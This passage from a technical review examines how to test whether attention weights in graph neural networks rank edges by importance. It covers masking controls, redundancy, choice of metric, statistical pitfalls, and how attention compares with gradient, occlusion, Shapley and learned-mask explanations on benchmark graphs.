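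The masking pattern can also reveal the label. If a ranking removes different edges from toxic and non-toxic molecules, a retrained network may learn to predict toxicity from which edges are missing. Accuracy then stays high even though the removed edges were informative.

These objections apply to the first test on graphs, because Fan and colleagues retrained a simpler network for every masked snapshot. Their correlations are better evidence about which years are informative than about which years GCN-SE relied on. Retraining is also impractical for testing one edge at a time, since Cora alone would require 5,429 training runs, not counting repeats to average out noise.

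### Smaller removals and prepared networks

Zheng and colleagues keep the original network but delete each edge in an explanation with a probability of 10%, rather than deleting them all. They average the fall in the predicted probability over 50 random draws, each of which leaves most of the graph intact.

To test this, they took artificial graphs and molecules where they knew which edges determine the label, and damaged the correct explanation by increasing amounts. A good measure should fall steadily as the explanation gets worse, giving a Spearman correlation of −1 between the measure and the amount of damage.

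| Dataset | Graph convolutional network, all edges deleted | Graph convolutional network, 10% deleted | GIN, all edges deleted | GIN, 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Deleting everything often gave useless or misleading scores, while the milder version was nearly perfect in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions scored worse explanations higher. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task. GIN may also have relied on something other than the planted grid, in which case the supposedly correct explanation was not faithful.

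The milder version has its own weakness when explanations are small. For the two-edge group in MUTAG, 81% of the random draws delete neither edge, so the score depends on the 19% that delete at least one.

*F-Fidelity*, a later paper by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), adds a preparation step, fine-tuning the network on inputs with random parts missing. The test then never removes a larger share of an input than the network was trained to handle. Because the fine-tuning doesn't use the explanations, the masking pattern can't leak the answer, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every ranking.

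They tested this on images, text and time series by adding increasing noise to an explanation and checking whether each measure ranked the noisier versions lower. The ideal correlation is again −1. For Grad-CAM explanations of small photographs, the correlation was 0.81 for plain deletion, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for the milder random deletion and −0.60 for the new method. The first three therefore tended to rank noisier explanations higher. On short reviews of films, plain deletion already reached −1.00, so the need for a remedy varies with the kind of data.

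A fine-tuned network differs from the original, though less than a network trained from scratch does. Fine-tuning may have changed the attention weights, so an experimenter who measures removal effects on the fine-tuned network should also take the attention weights from it, and the resulting correlation describes that network rather than the original.

Some graph attention networks need little extra preparation for masking. When Veličković and colleagues trained their Cora model, they set a random 60% of the attention weights to zero at each training step, so the network learned to classify papers even when many of their neighbours' messages were missing. Masking a single citation link is unlikely to give such a network an unfamiliar input, but removing half the edges of a graph or cutting a bond out of a molecule still might.

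## What a change in performance and a correlation can show

Even when masking removes exactly the intended input, the resulting change in performance may be a poor measure of that input's importance. The network may have a second source for the same information, or the chosen metric may not register the effect. A correlation can also come from something other than attention, such as an edge's distance from the node that the network is classifying. An experimenter can check for most of these problems with a control on the same model.

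### Neighbours that duplicate or complete each other

Suppose a network gives paper P's topic a probability of 0.95, and neighbours A and B receive nearly all the attention. In one version of the network, A and B carry the same information, so either is enough to identify the topic. In another, identifying it takes both. A third neighbour, C, adds a little in both versions.

| Neighbours masked | Probability if A or B is enough | Probability if the network needs both |
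|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If either is enough, A and B each have a removal effect of zero, and C ranks first although it has the least attention. If the network needs both, A and B each get credit for the whole fall of 0.75, and their separate effects add up to twice their joint effect. Writing $\Delta$ for a removal effect, an experimenter can detect both cases by computing

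$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

This is 0.75 for the duplicates, −0.75 for the pair that the network needs together, and zero when the effects simply add.

Chaszczewicz recounts the same objection from Faber and colleagues, who work with whole graphs. If either of two patterns is enough to put a graph in a class, and a graph contains both, removing one changes nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. In a network, this can happen when a later unit is close to its maximum, so a second input hardly raises it.

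Mueller also describes components of language models that take over when an experimenter disables another component. Structural deletion has a similar effect in a graph attention layer, because removing one neighbour raises the weights of the remaining ones.

In a language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), disabling one unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", since training had spread the distinction over many units. It recommends removing a feature from all of them at once.

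Removing a feature reduces performance less when another feature partly duplicates it, at least if the experimenter retrains the model. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) simulated this by retraining a linear model without its one important feature. The feature's measured importance was clear when a second feature had a correlation of 0.2 with it, but shrank at a correlation of 0.8 because the retrained model could use the second feature instead. For two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, the loss in performance is $1-\rho^2$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, which is 96% at 0.2 and 36% at 0.8.

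It is uncertain how often redundancy spoils a masking test. Mueller notes that causes in a neural network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect, and that nobody had yet demonstrated complete duplication of this kind in a large language model. Redundancy is also an easy way to explain away a low correlation. An experimenter who appeals to it should mask the suspected duplicates together. If the output still doesn't change, those inputs are unimportant to it.

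Testing every combination is rarely possible. A node with ten neighbours has 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty sets to test. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which at each step masks the additional input that increases the effect most. The search can stall on exact duplicates, because masking only one of them has no effect and so provides no basis for selecting it.

Mueller also suggests adding inputs as well as removing them. If paper P starts without neighbours, adding A alone raises the probability from about 0.20 to about 0.95 when either neighbour is enough, but has no effect when both are necessary. Adding inputs one at a time therefore finds duplicates but misses inputs that only work together, while masking them one at a time does the reverse. Shapley values combine the two methods by averaging an input's effect over sets of every size.

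### Accuracy, probability or class score

The measure of performance also affects the ranking. In the table below, masking one neighbour lowers the log-odds of the predicted class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2 for each of two papers.

| Paper | Log-odds before and after | Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction | 5 → 3 | 0.993 → 0.953 | 0.04 | No |
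| Uncertain prediction | 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.46 | Yes |

The two neighbours are equally important by log-odds, but one is eleven times as important as the other by probability, and only one matters by accuracy. If an experimenter pools edges from many papers and measures probability, the correlation partly reflects how confident the network was about each paper.

Accuracy is the least sensitive of these measures. If masking turns 30 correct predictions into mistakes and 30 mistakes into correct predictions, accuracy stays the same although 60 predictions have changed. Accuracy is still the right measure for testing whether an input helps the network answer correctly.

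A different weakness of the raw class score, or logit, is that it can change when the probabilities don't. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and masking lowers each score by 1. The first class's score falls, but every probability stays the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Di Mauro and colleagues compared edge rankings using the class score, then repeated the comparison using the log-odds and the probability. On the graphs that contain a house or a ring, the kind of removal had a clear effect on the comparison when they used the probability, but not when they used the class score. On SPMotif, another artificial dataset, the effect was clear with the class score and disappeared with the other two measures. They conclude that the three measures are not "rescalings of one another".

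An attention weight is the same whichever class's confidence the experimenter follows, but a neighbour can deserve a large weight for ruling out one class while doing little for another. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast-scan test, where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and last-layer attention scored 0.407 when they computed Grad-CAM for the class whose confidence they followed. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the classes, it scored 0.475, worse than attention. The total variation distance that Jain and Wallace used suits attention better because it covers all the classes.

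### Absolute changes

Many experimenters discard the sign of the change. Suppose masking poles raises a vehicle's position error from 10 to 12 centimetres, and masking cars lowers it from 10 to 7. The absolute changes are 2 and 3, so cars rank as more important even though the estimate is better without them. Panagiotaki and colleagues used this measure for their street scenes. It shows how much the error depends on a class of objects, but it doesn't show whether the class contributes to good performance, although they interpreted it that way.

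The objection does not apply to an absolute change in the output, such as how many megawatts a forecast changes by in *GraphToolbox*, because a rise in a forecast is neither good nor bad.

Taking absolute values also makes noise look like importance. If masking an irrelevant class shifts the error up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the signed changes average zero over many scans, but the absolute changes average about 0.8 centimetres. A class therefore gets a higher score if masking it shifts the error more, even if the shifts have no consistent direction.

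### Larger groups

Removing more inputs usually changes the output more, regardless of their attention weights. For example, if 20 equally useful points each have an attention weight of 0.05 and are split into groups of 2, 6 and 12, the groups' total weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If masking each point lowers accuracy by 0.01, masking the groups lowers it by 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12. The correlation between total weight and lost accuracy is then 1, even though every point has the same weight.

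Something similar affects the larger sets in the street-scene test. Masking three random classes produced a larger distance between the attention distributions than masking a single top-ranked class. Masking more classes therefore increased both quantities that Panagiotaki and colleagues correlated.

Masking groups to overcome redundancy can introduce the same problem. *Visualization for Histopathology Images using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) ranks cell nuclei in tissue images by how much the predicted probability drops when they are masked. It masks each nucleus together with all its neighbours to make the drop clearer. This masks more of the graph for a nucleus in a crowded area than for an isolated one, so the score partly measures crowding.

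The control is a random set of the same size. In *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, each feeder's network had a normalised error of 0.8956 with no neighbours and 0.8763 with all of them. Campagne and colleagues then kept only a share of each feeder's neighbours:

| Share kept | Highest attention | Random | Lowest attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.8768 | 0.8835 | 0.8912 |
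| A quarter | 0.8862 | 0.8938 | 0.9079 |
| A tenth | 0.8931 | 0.9031 | 0.9218 |

The half of the neighbours with the most attention preserved 97% of the benefit of having neighbours, and a random half preserved 63%, so the 97% is weaker support for attention than it would seem alone. Even replacing the real neighbours with arbitrary feeders reduced the error to 0.8816. Most of the benefit came from averaging over some other feeders, and the attention ranking added a smaller amount.

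At every share, the lowest-attention neighbours gave a worse forecast than random ones, so low attention was informative too. With a tenth of the edges, or about one neighbour per feeder, they made the forecast worse than using no neighbours at all. However, Campagne and colleagues averaged the attention over the same test period in which they measured the error, so the ranking was not fixed in advance.

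### Too few units

A correlation over a few units can be high by chance. With three units, a random order has a one in six chance of giving a Spearman correlation of 1. With four units, even a perfect correlation isn't significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, because 2 of the 24 possible orders (about 8%) give 1 or −1. To be significant, the correlation has to reach about 0.89 with six units, 0.65 with ten, 0.45 with twenty and 0.28 with fifty. This is why most of the correlations that Fan and colleagues found over ten or twelve snapshots were inconclusive.

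Small neighbourhoods are still useful if there are many of them. If three neighbours are ranked at random, Spearman's correlation averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.71. Over 200 independent nodes with three neighbours each, the average correlation has a standard error of 0.05, so an average of 0.15 would be good evidence of a weak relation between attention and the change in performance.

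The statistical significance of a correlation does not measure its strength. In Jain and Wallace's tests, the average correlation between attention and leave-one-out was slightly higher on single sentences from film reviews than on whole reviews. But the correlation was significant for only 47% of the sentences, compared with nearly all of the reviews, which were much longer. Jain and Wallace say that how strong a correlation should be is "admittedly subjective".

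### Pooling near and far edges

A correlation can also appear when an experimenter combines groups that each have no correlation within them. The invented figures below are for four edges into the node that the network is classifying and four edges one step further away.

| Near edges: attention | Fall in probability | Far edges: attention | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
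| 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Over all eight edges, Spearman's correlation between attention and effect is 0.76, which is statistically significant. Within the near edges alone, and within the far edges alone, it is zero. The whole correlation arises because near edges have more attention and larger effects than far ones.

In the French electricity forecasts of *GraphToolbox*, removing any direct neighbour changed the forecast by at least 27 megawatts, while removing a region two edges away changed it by about 10. Any score that is higher for near regions would therefore correlate well with removal effects over all regions. The published correlation avoids this problem because it covers only direct neighbours.

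Pooling can also hide a relation. If attention ranks every paper's neighbours correctly, but papers with a few heavily weighted neighbours also have the most confident predictions, the largest weights occur with the smallest falls in probability. The pooled correlation could then be close to zero.

Computing the correlation among one node's neighbours at a time and averaging the results avoids both errors. A permutation test can also avoid them if it shuffles attention separately among the near edges and among the far edges. For the eight edges in the table, this gives an average correlation of 0.76, so the observed value of 0.76 is no better than chance. Shuffling attention over all eight edges together gives an average of zero, which makes 0.76 look misleadingly impressive.

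Permutation tests can also account for dependence between units that share a part. Campagne and colleagues tested whether regions that are close on the map also have similar descriptions inside a network. Twelve regions make 66 pairs, but each region appears in eleven of them. For a network that used no graph, the Spearman correlation was 0.148. Treating the pairs as independent would give a p-value of about 0.24. Campagne and colleagues instead shuffled the names of the regions 9,999 times, which keeps the dependence between pairs, and found a p-value of 0.375. Edges that share a sender or receiver need similar treatment.

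### How noise limits the correlation

Two quantities cannot correlate strongly if either one is mostly noise. The reliability of a measurement is the correlation between two independent repetitions of it. If $r_{aa}$ and $r_{ee}$ are the reliabilities of attention and the removal effects, and $r$ is the correlation between their stable parts, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{r_{aa}\, r_{ee}}$$

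If two measures have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, the correlation between them would be only $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.40}$, or about 0.62, even if their stable parts agreed perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be close to the maximum. Such reliabilities are realistic, since rankings by removal effect in *GraphToolbox* had correlations as low as 0.03 between training runs.

Averaging over three training runs increases the reliability of the removal effects from 0.40 to 0.67 and raises the limit on the correlation to 0.81. Averaging over ten runs raises the limit to 0.93. The result then describes what such networks have in common rather than any one network. The formula also assumes that run-to-run changes in attention are unrelated to those in removal effects. If the two changed together perfectly, a correlation of up to 0.79 would be possible within a single run.

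Repeated training can also reveal when a pattern in the attention weights is due to chance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes texts altered so that some grammatical articles predicted the label and other, very similar articles did not. In one trained model, attention fell only on the predictive articles. This pattern did not persist across ten more training runs, and attention on the non-predictive articles was sometimes higher than chance.

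An experimenter testing a result across training runs should count the runs, not the graphs, as independent observations. Di Mauro and colleagues did this by reducing the results from each of ten random starting points to one number and considering every way of flipping the ten signs. If all ten numbers are positive, the two-sided p-value is 2 in 1,024, however many graphs each network classified.

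### The unimportant tail

As in the dispute over text models, a low correlation may also come from differences in how inputs that hardly matter are ranked. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) illustrates this with a ranking of 26 items. Swapping the first two lowers the Kendall correlation from 1 to 0.994, and so does swapping the last two.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that rank correlation can be misleading. They applied an attention-based method and five other methods to a small Transformer processing a sentence from a film review. The methods highlighted roughly the same words, and all but one highlighted "technically", yet the average Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.01.

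The tail makes the noise problem worse because tiny removal effects are often the least reliable. Comparing only the top *k* inputs helps, but Neely and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose a *k* that suits every model and dataset. Poolpol and colleagues report results for both the full deletion curve and its first 30%. Grad-CAM tied with a method that combines attention and gradients over the full curve, but the combined method did slightly better over the first 30%, scoring 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better).

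Another option is to weight each pair of inputs by the difference between their removal effects. In the first example of paper P, where attention ranked only A and B in the wrong order, this lowers the Kendall correlation from 0.67 to 0.57, because A and B are the two most important neighbours. If attention had misordered only C and D instead, the weighted correlation would have been 0.91.

### Controls for a masking test

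| Control | What else could explain the result | Result that favours attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | Removing any inputs does damage | The top set does more damage than random sets |
| The bottom *k* inputs | Attention finds a few vital inputs but misjudges the rest | The bottom set does less damage than random sets |
| Comparison within one node's neighbours | Distance, neighbourhood size or confidence | The correlation remains |
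| Masking pairs, and adding inputs | Duplicates or joint needs | Attention also predicts the joint effects |
| Several training seeds | An accident of one training run | The relation recurs |
| Shuffling attention within neighbourhoods | Chance, or the shape of the graph | The real weights beat nearly all shuffles |
| An untrained network | The arithmetic of the attention layer | The trained network's correlation is clearly higher |

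Attention could pass a masking test even in an untrained network, because masking a larger weight removes a larger term from the sum, as in GCN-SE. Poolpol and colleagues cite a related finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods for explaining image classifiers can be insensitive to the network's learned parameters. Suppose the weights and message sizes in a single layer are independent, and their logarithms are normally distributed with equal variance. Under message suppression, even an untrained network would then show a Spearman's correlation of about 0.69 between weight and removal effect.

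Such a correlation would be real, because messages with larger weights do contribute more to that layer's output. But it would result from the formula, and would not show that training had directed attention to useful inputs. Untrained weights may also be almost equal, in which case the control provides little evidence, and a better test is to shuffle the trained weights among each node's neighbours and rerun the network.

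### What a pass or a fail supports

Passing the test with these controls supports the claim that, for one model, one kind of masking and one measure, removing inputs with more attention tends to have a larger effect. Individual comparisons can still be unreliable. With a Kendall correlation of 0.6, attention ranks 80% of pairs correctly, so a user who compares two edges would be wrong one time in five. Di Mauro and colleagues add that a large area under a deletion curve shows only that the output is sensitive to the masking. It does not show that the ranking identifies the true pattern in the data or a cause in the world.

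A failure to find a correlation is harder to interpret, because the test may be too weak to detect one. With ten units, a test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. An experimenter can check the test by trying it on a ranking that should pass. If the same units recur throughout the test data, as regions and object classes do, the experimenter can measure the effect of removing each unit in one half of the data and use those effects to rank the units for the other half. If that ranking also fails, the experiment provides no evidence about attention.

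If it passes and attention fails, and masking inputs together reveals no duplicates, the experimenter can conclude that these attention numbers do not rank the inputs by the effect of removing them. This conclusion applies only to the numbers tested, because another way of combining the same weights may do much better, as GATT did on Cora.

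## Gradient-based and erasure-based measures of importance

Researchers who don't want to rely on attention weights usually use gradients or erasure. Gradients measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and erasure measures how much the output changes when an input is missing. Researchers also use both methods to evaluate attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did for text. But each method overlooks some important inputs, and in some networks the two are the same calculation.

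### Gradients and saturation

The simplest gradient method is the saliency map, which began in image classification. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, adapt it to graphs by giving neighbour $i$ of node $k$ the score

$$M_k(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial y_{kc}}{\partial X_{ij}}\right|$$

where $y_{kc}$ is the score of the class $c$ that the network predicts for $k$, and $X_{ij}$ is the neighbour's $j$-th feature out of $N$. Because of the absolute value, a neighbour that counts against the predicted class can score as high as one that supports it.

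An experimenter can also compute gradients for edges. Each edge gets a strength $\omega$, which is 1 in the original graph, and the edge gradient is the rate at which the output changes as $\omega$ moves away from 1. One backward pass gives the gradients of all edges, whereas removing edges one by one takes a separate run for each.

Gradients fail when the output has saturated. Suppose it depends on one edge's strength as

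$$f(\omega) = \min(4\omega,\, 1)$$

Removing the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the edge is essential. But the function is flat at $\omega = 1$, so the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, a common variant. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) argue in *GNNExplainer* that graphs are especially prone to this problem. An edge is either present or absent, and the gradient may be very large over a small part of the range in between and uninformative elsewhere.

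Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, such as a graph without edges, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 4 over the first quarter of the path and zero over the rest, so the average is 1, which equals the effect of removing the edge. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Completeness guarantees the total but doesn't ensure that the method divides it correctly among the inputs. The scores also depend on the baseline, and the method runs the network on graphs with partial-strength edges, which were absent from its training data. Each step along the path requires a backward pass, and too few steps can miss a short, steep section. Two steps, at strengths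 of 0.5 and 1, would give this essential edge a score of zero.

Llorente and colleagues compared saliency maps with three variants. Two change how gradients pass through the network's nonlinear functions, and the third averages over noisy copies of the input. These methods give noticeably different results on images, but their explanations were almost the same on graph networks.

How well gradients identify important edges depends on the network and the data. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the 10% of edges with the largest gradients around each node. Their score combines how much confidence the model loses without those edges with how well its prediction holds up when only those edges remain. They subtracted the score for random edges, so zero means no better than random. For a graph attention network, gradients scored 25.8 on WikiCS,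 a graph of Wikipedia articles, but 11.3 on Cora and 3.4 on Citeseer. If attention disagrees with gradients on Citeseer, the reason may be that gradients identify important edges poorly there.

### Gradients with fixed or changing attention

In an attention layer, the gradient also depends on whether the attention weights are held fixed when it is computed. Jain and Wallace held them fixed. For a single layer with output $y = \sum_j a_j x_j$, the derivative with respect to the message $x_j$ is then $a_j$, so attention and gradient would correlate perfectly, whatever the network had learned.

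Their text classifiers also had an encoder before the attention layer and a classifier after it. But if the encoder processes each word separately, the word's attention weight is still a factor in its gradient. This may explain part of the high correlation between attention and gradients in the simple encoder. It can't explain why that encoder's attention also correlated more strongly with leave-one-out, which doesn't use gradients.

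For edges, fixing the attention weights gives a gradient of $a_j x_j$ with respect to the strength of message $j$. This is exactly the effect of message suppression. If the edge's strength instead enters before the weights are normalised, so that edge $j$ has weight $\omega_j \exp(e_j)/\sum_k \omega_k \exp(e_k)$, the gradient at full strength is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \omega_j} = a_j\,(x_j - y)$$

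For node Q from the earlier examples, whose output is 2, the two gradients are quite different:

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Gradient, fixed attention | Gradient, changing attention | Fall in output after structural deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.43 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

When the attention weights can change, the gradient is $1 - a_j$ times the deletion effect, so it underestimates that effect most for heavily weighted neighbours. Choosing whether to fix the weights therefore also means choosing between two kinds of removal.

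### Occlusion and learned masks

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, measures the full effect of 1 for the saturated edge above. But it requires rerunning the model for every edge, and it misses inputs that duplicate each other.

GNNExplainer searches for a whole set of edges instead. For one prediction, it looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that leaves the network as certain of its answer $Y$ as possible. Ying and colleagues express this as maximising the mutual information

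$$\mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since a graph has far too many subgraphs to try, they give each edge an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and improve all the strengths together by gradient descent. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\Omega}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(Y, f(G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha \lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

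Here $\Omega$ is the list of strengths, and $G_\Omega$ is the graph with those strengths. The first term penalises a change in the prediction, the second penalises large explanations, and the third pushes each strength towards 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer can also mask node features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it was already zero, even when that zero matters to the prediction, so Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn from other nodes.

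The search has to start again for every prediction. PGExplainer avoids this by training a small network on many predictions. The network predicts an edge's strength from the descriptions of the edge's two ends and of the target node. GraphMask learns separate masks for each layer, so it can keep an edge in one layer and drop it in another. Using attention still takes much less computation. Shin and colleagues report that GATT, their method for combining attention weights across layers, was up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer at scoring edges for 10,000 nodes.

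Ying and colleagues argued for a learned mask partly because an edge's attention weight is the same whichever node the network is classifying. This is a sound objection to raw weights and plain averages, but not to GATT.

### Shapley values and redundant inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution when an experimenter adds the inputs one by one in every possible order:

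$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present.

In the earlier example, either neighbour A or neighbour B is enough on its own to raise the probability of paper P's topic from 0.20 to 0.95. The neighbour added first contributes 0.75, and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.375, whereas occlusion gives both zero.

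If the network needs both neighbours, the one added second contributes the whole 0.75, so the Shapley values are again 0.375 each. They divide the joint effect sensibly in both cases but, unlike occlusion, don't distinguish the two cases.

The methods can be compared on one formula for redundant edges, $f = \min(\omega_A + \omega_B,\, 1)$, with both edges at full strength:

| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
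|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned mask with small penalties | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

The learned mask keeps one edge and drops the other, because keeping both increases the penalty without improving the prediction. Which edge it keeps depends on its starting point. The first three methods all score both edges as unimportant, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

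Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each additional neighbour, so in practice experimenters sample random orders of the neighbours. Many subsets also leave out most of the graph, which can give the network inputs unlike its training data.

### Different names for the same calculation

He and colleagues proved that several of these methods coincide under certain conditions. Their main results concern binary classification networks that sum their messages and have no bias terms.

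If such a network is also linear, its output is a linear function of the strength $\omega$ of one edge in one layer, $f(\omega) = c + k\omega$. The gradient is $k$, and removing the edge from that layer changes the output by $f(1) - f(0)$, which is also $k$. Gradients and occlusion therefore give the same result for any number of layers, provided the experimenter treats each layer's copy of an edge separately. They can differ if the copies share one $\omega$. If a message crosses the same edge in two layers, the output may contain $\omega^2$, whose gradient is 2 at full strength ($\omega = 1$), while removing the edge changes it by 1.

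He and colleagues also showed that GNNExplainer largely follows the signs of the gradients. Leaving the penalties aside, the best strength for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive at every strength from 0 to 1, and 0 if its gradient is always negative. GNNExplainer therefore gives about the same score to an edge that counts against the prediction as to one that doesn't matter.

He and colleagues tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, ten of them red and ten blue, with a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. A mask that kept only the edges with positive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's mask, where 1 means the two are proportional. When they ran GNNExplainer for the opposite class, it found the edges that counted against the original prediction. On this task, GNNExplainer gave almost the same result as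 the signs of the gradients, although Ying and colleagues, who developed it, had called gradient methods unsuitable for graphs.

In a four-layer network that predicts how far a node is from an infected one, the similarity was 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 has a similarity of about 0.87 with a mask that keeps every edge. He and colleagues included both masks as baselines. They also found that in networks that classify whole graphs, almost every edge's gradient changed sign at some edge strength between 0 and 1, so the condition for their theorem about GNNExplainer was usually not met.

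The theorems don't cover graph attention networks, which He and colleagues included in their experiments, because the softmax makes the output nonlinear in an edge's strength. Still, the results show that agreement between gradients and occlusion is not independent confirmation, because in a nearly linear network the two will agree whether or not they capture everything that matters. This may be part of why Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

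### Comparisons with a planted answer

Researchers can also compare methods on graphs built so that they know which edges determine the label. Shin and colleagues used two such datasets, BA-Shapes and Infection. BA-Shapes has 80 house-shaped patterns attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the correct edges are those of the houses. In Infection, the correct edges form the path from an infected node to the target.

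The study compared GATT and plain averages of attention with seven other methods on three-layer networks. Each score below is the chance that a correct edge ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
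| Saliency | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GraphMask | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Only GATT scored above 0.85 in all four columns. FastDnX, which explains a simplified copy of the network, was the best on BA-Shapes but scored close to chance on Infection with GATv2. Integrated Gradients did much worse than plain saliency on BA-Shapes, even though it is designed to correct for saturation.

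Some of GATT's success on BA-Shapes may come from favouring edges near the target, because a node in a house is surrounded by the edges of that house. Chaszczewicz, citing Faber and colleagues, warns that trivial rankings, such as a list of the nearest nodes, can score well on planted answers. Shin and colleagues observed that GATT strongly favours closer edges even within a house. A ranking by distance alone would show how much of the 0.96 comes from favouring nearby edges. The Infection result is stronger evidence, since Faber and colleagues designed that dataset to avoid such shortcuts.

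### Training attention to find the known nodes

*Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) uses tasks built so that the right nodes are known, and studies when attention finds them by itself. The attention applies to nodes instead of edges and scales each node's vector. In this paper's version, the network also drops nodes whose weight falls below a threshold.

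They set three tasks. In the first, the network counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones, so only the green nodes matter. In the second, it counts triangles, and a node matters in proportion to the number of triangles it belongs to. In the third, it recognises handwritten digits from graphs of up to 75 image patches, and the patches that contain ink matter.

They trained attention in three ways. The first used only the task itself, and the second also penalised attention for differing from the known answer. The third replaced the known answer with removal effects. For this version they first trained a similar network without attention, removed one node at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved from $y$ to $y_i$. The target for node $i$'s attention was its share of the total change:

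$$\alpha_i^{\mathrm{WS}} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

The results below, for their stronger architecture, give the percentage chance that an important node ranks above an unimportant one. The last column is for ranking nodes directly by the effect of removing them, measured in the network without attention.

| Task | Attention, task only | Attention, known answer | Attention, removal effects | Removal effects themselves |
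|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green nodes | 67 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Triangles | 77 | 96 | 88 | 79 |
| Digits | 78 | 100 | 96.5 | 72 |

Without extra guidance, attention did not reliably identify the important nodes. Its score on the green-node and digit tasks varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points. In 100 runs of the green-node task, success depended heavily on whether the attention parameters happened to start near values that favour green. Knyazev and colleagues explain that a node's attention weight also scales the training signal for that node, so an early mistake reinforces itself.

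Correct attention helped most on unfamiliar data. On larger graphs with new colours, one network counted correctly in 26% of cases without attention, 11% with attention trained on the task alone and 89% with attention trained on the known answer.

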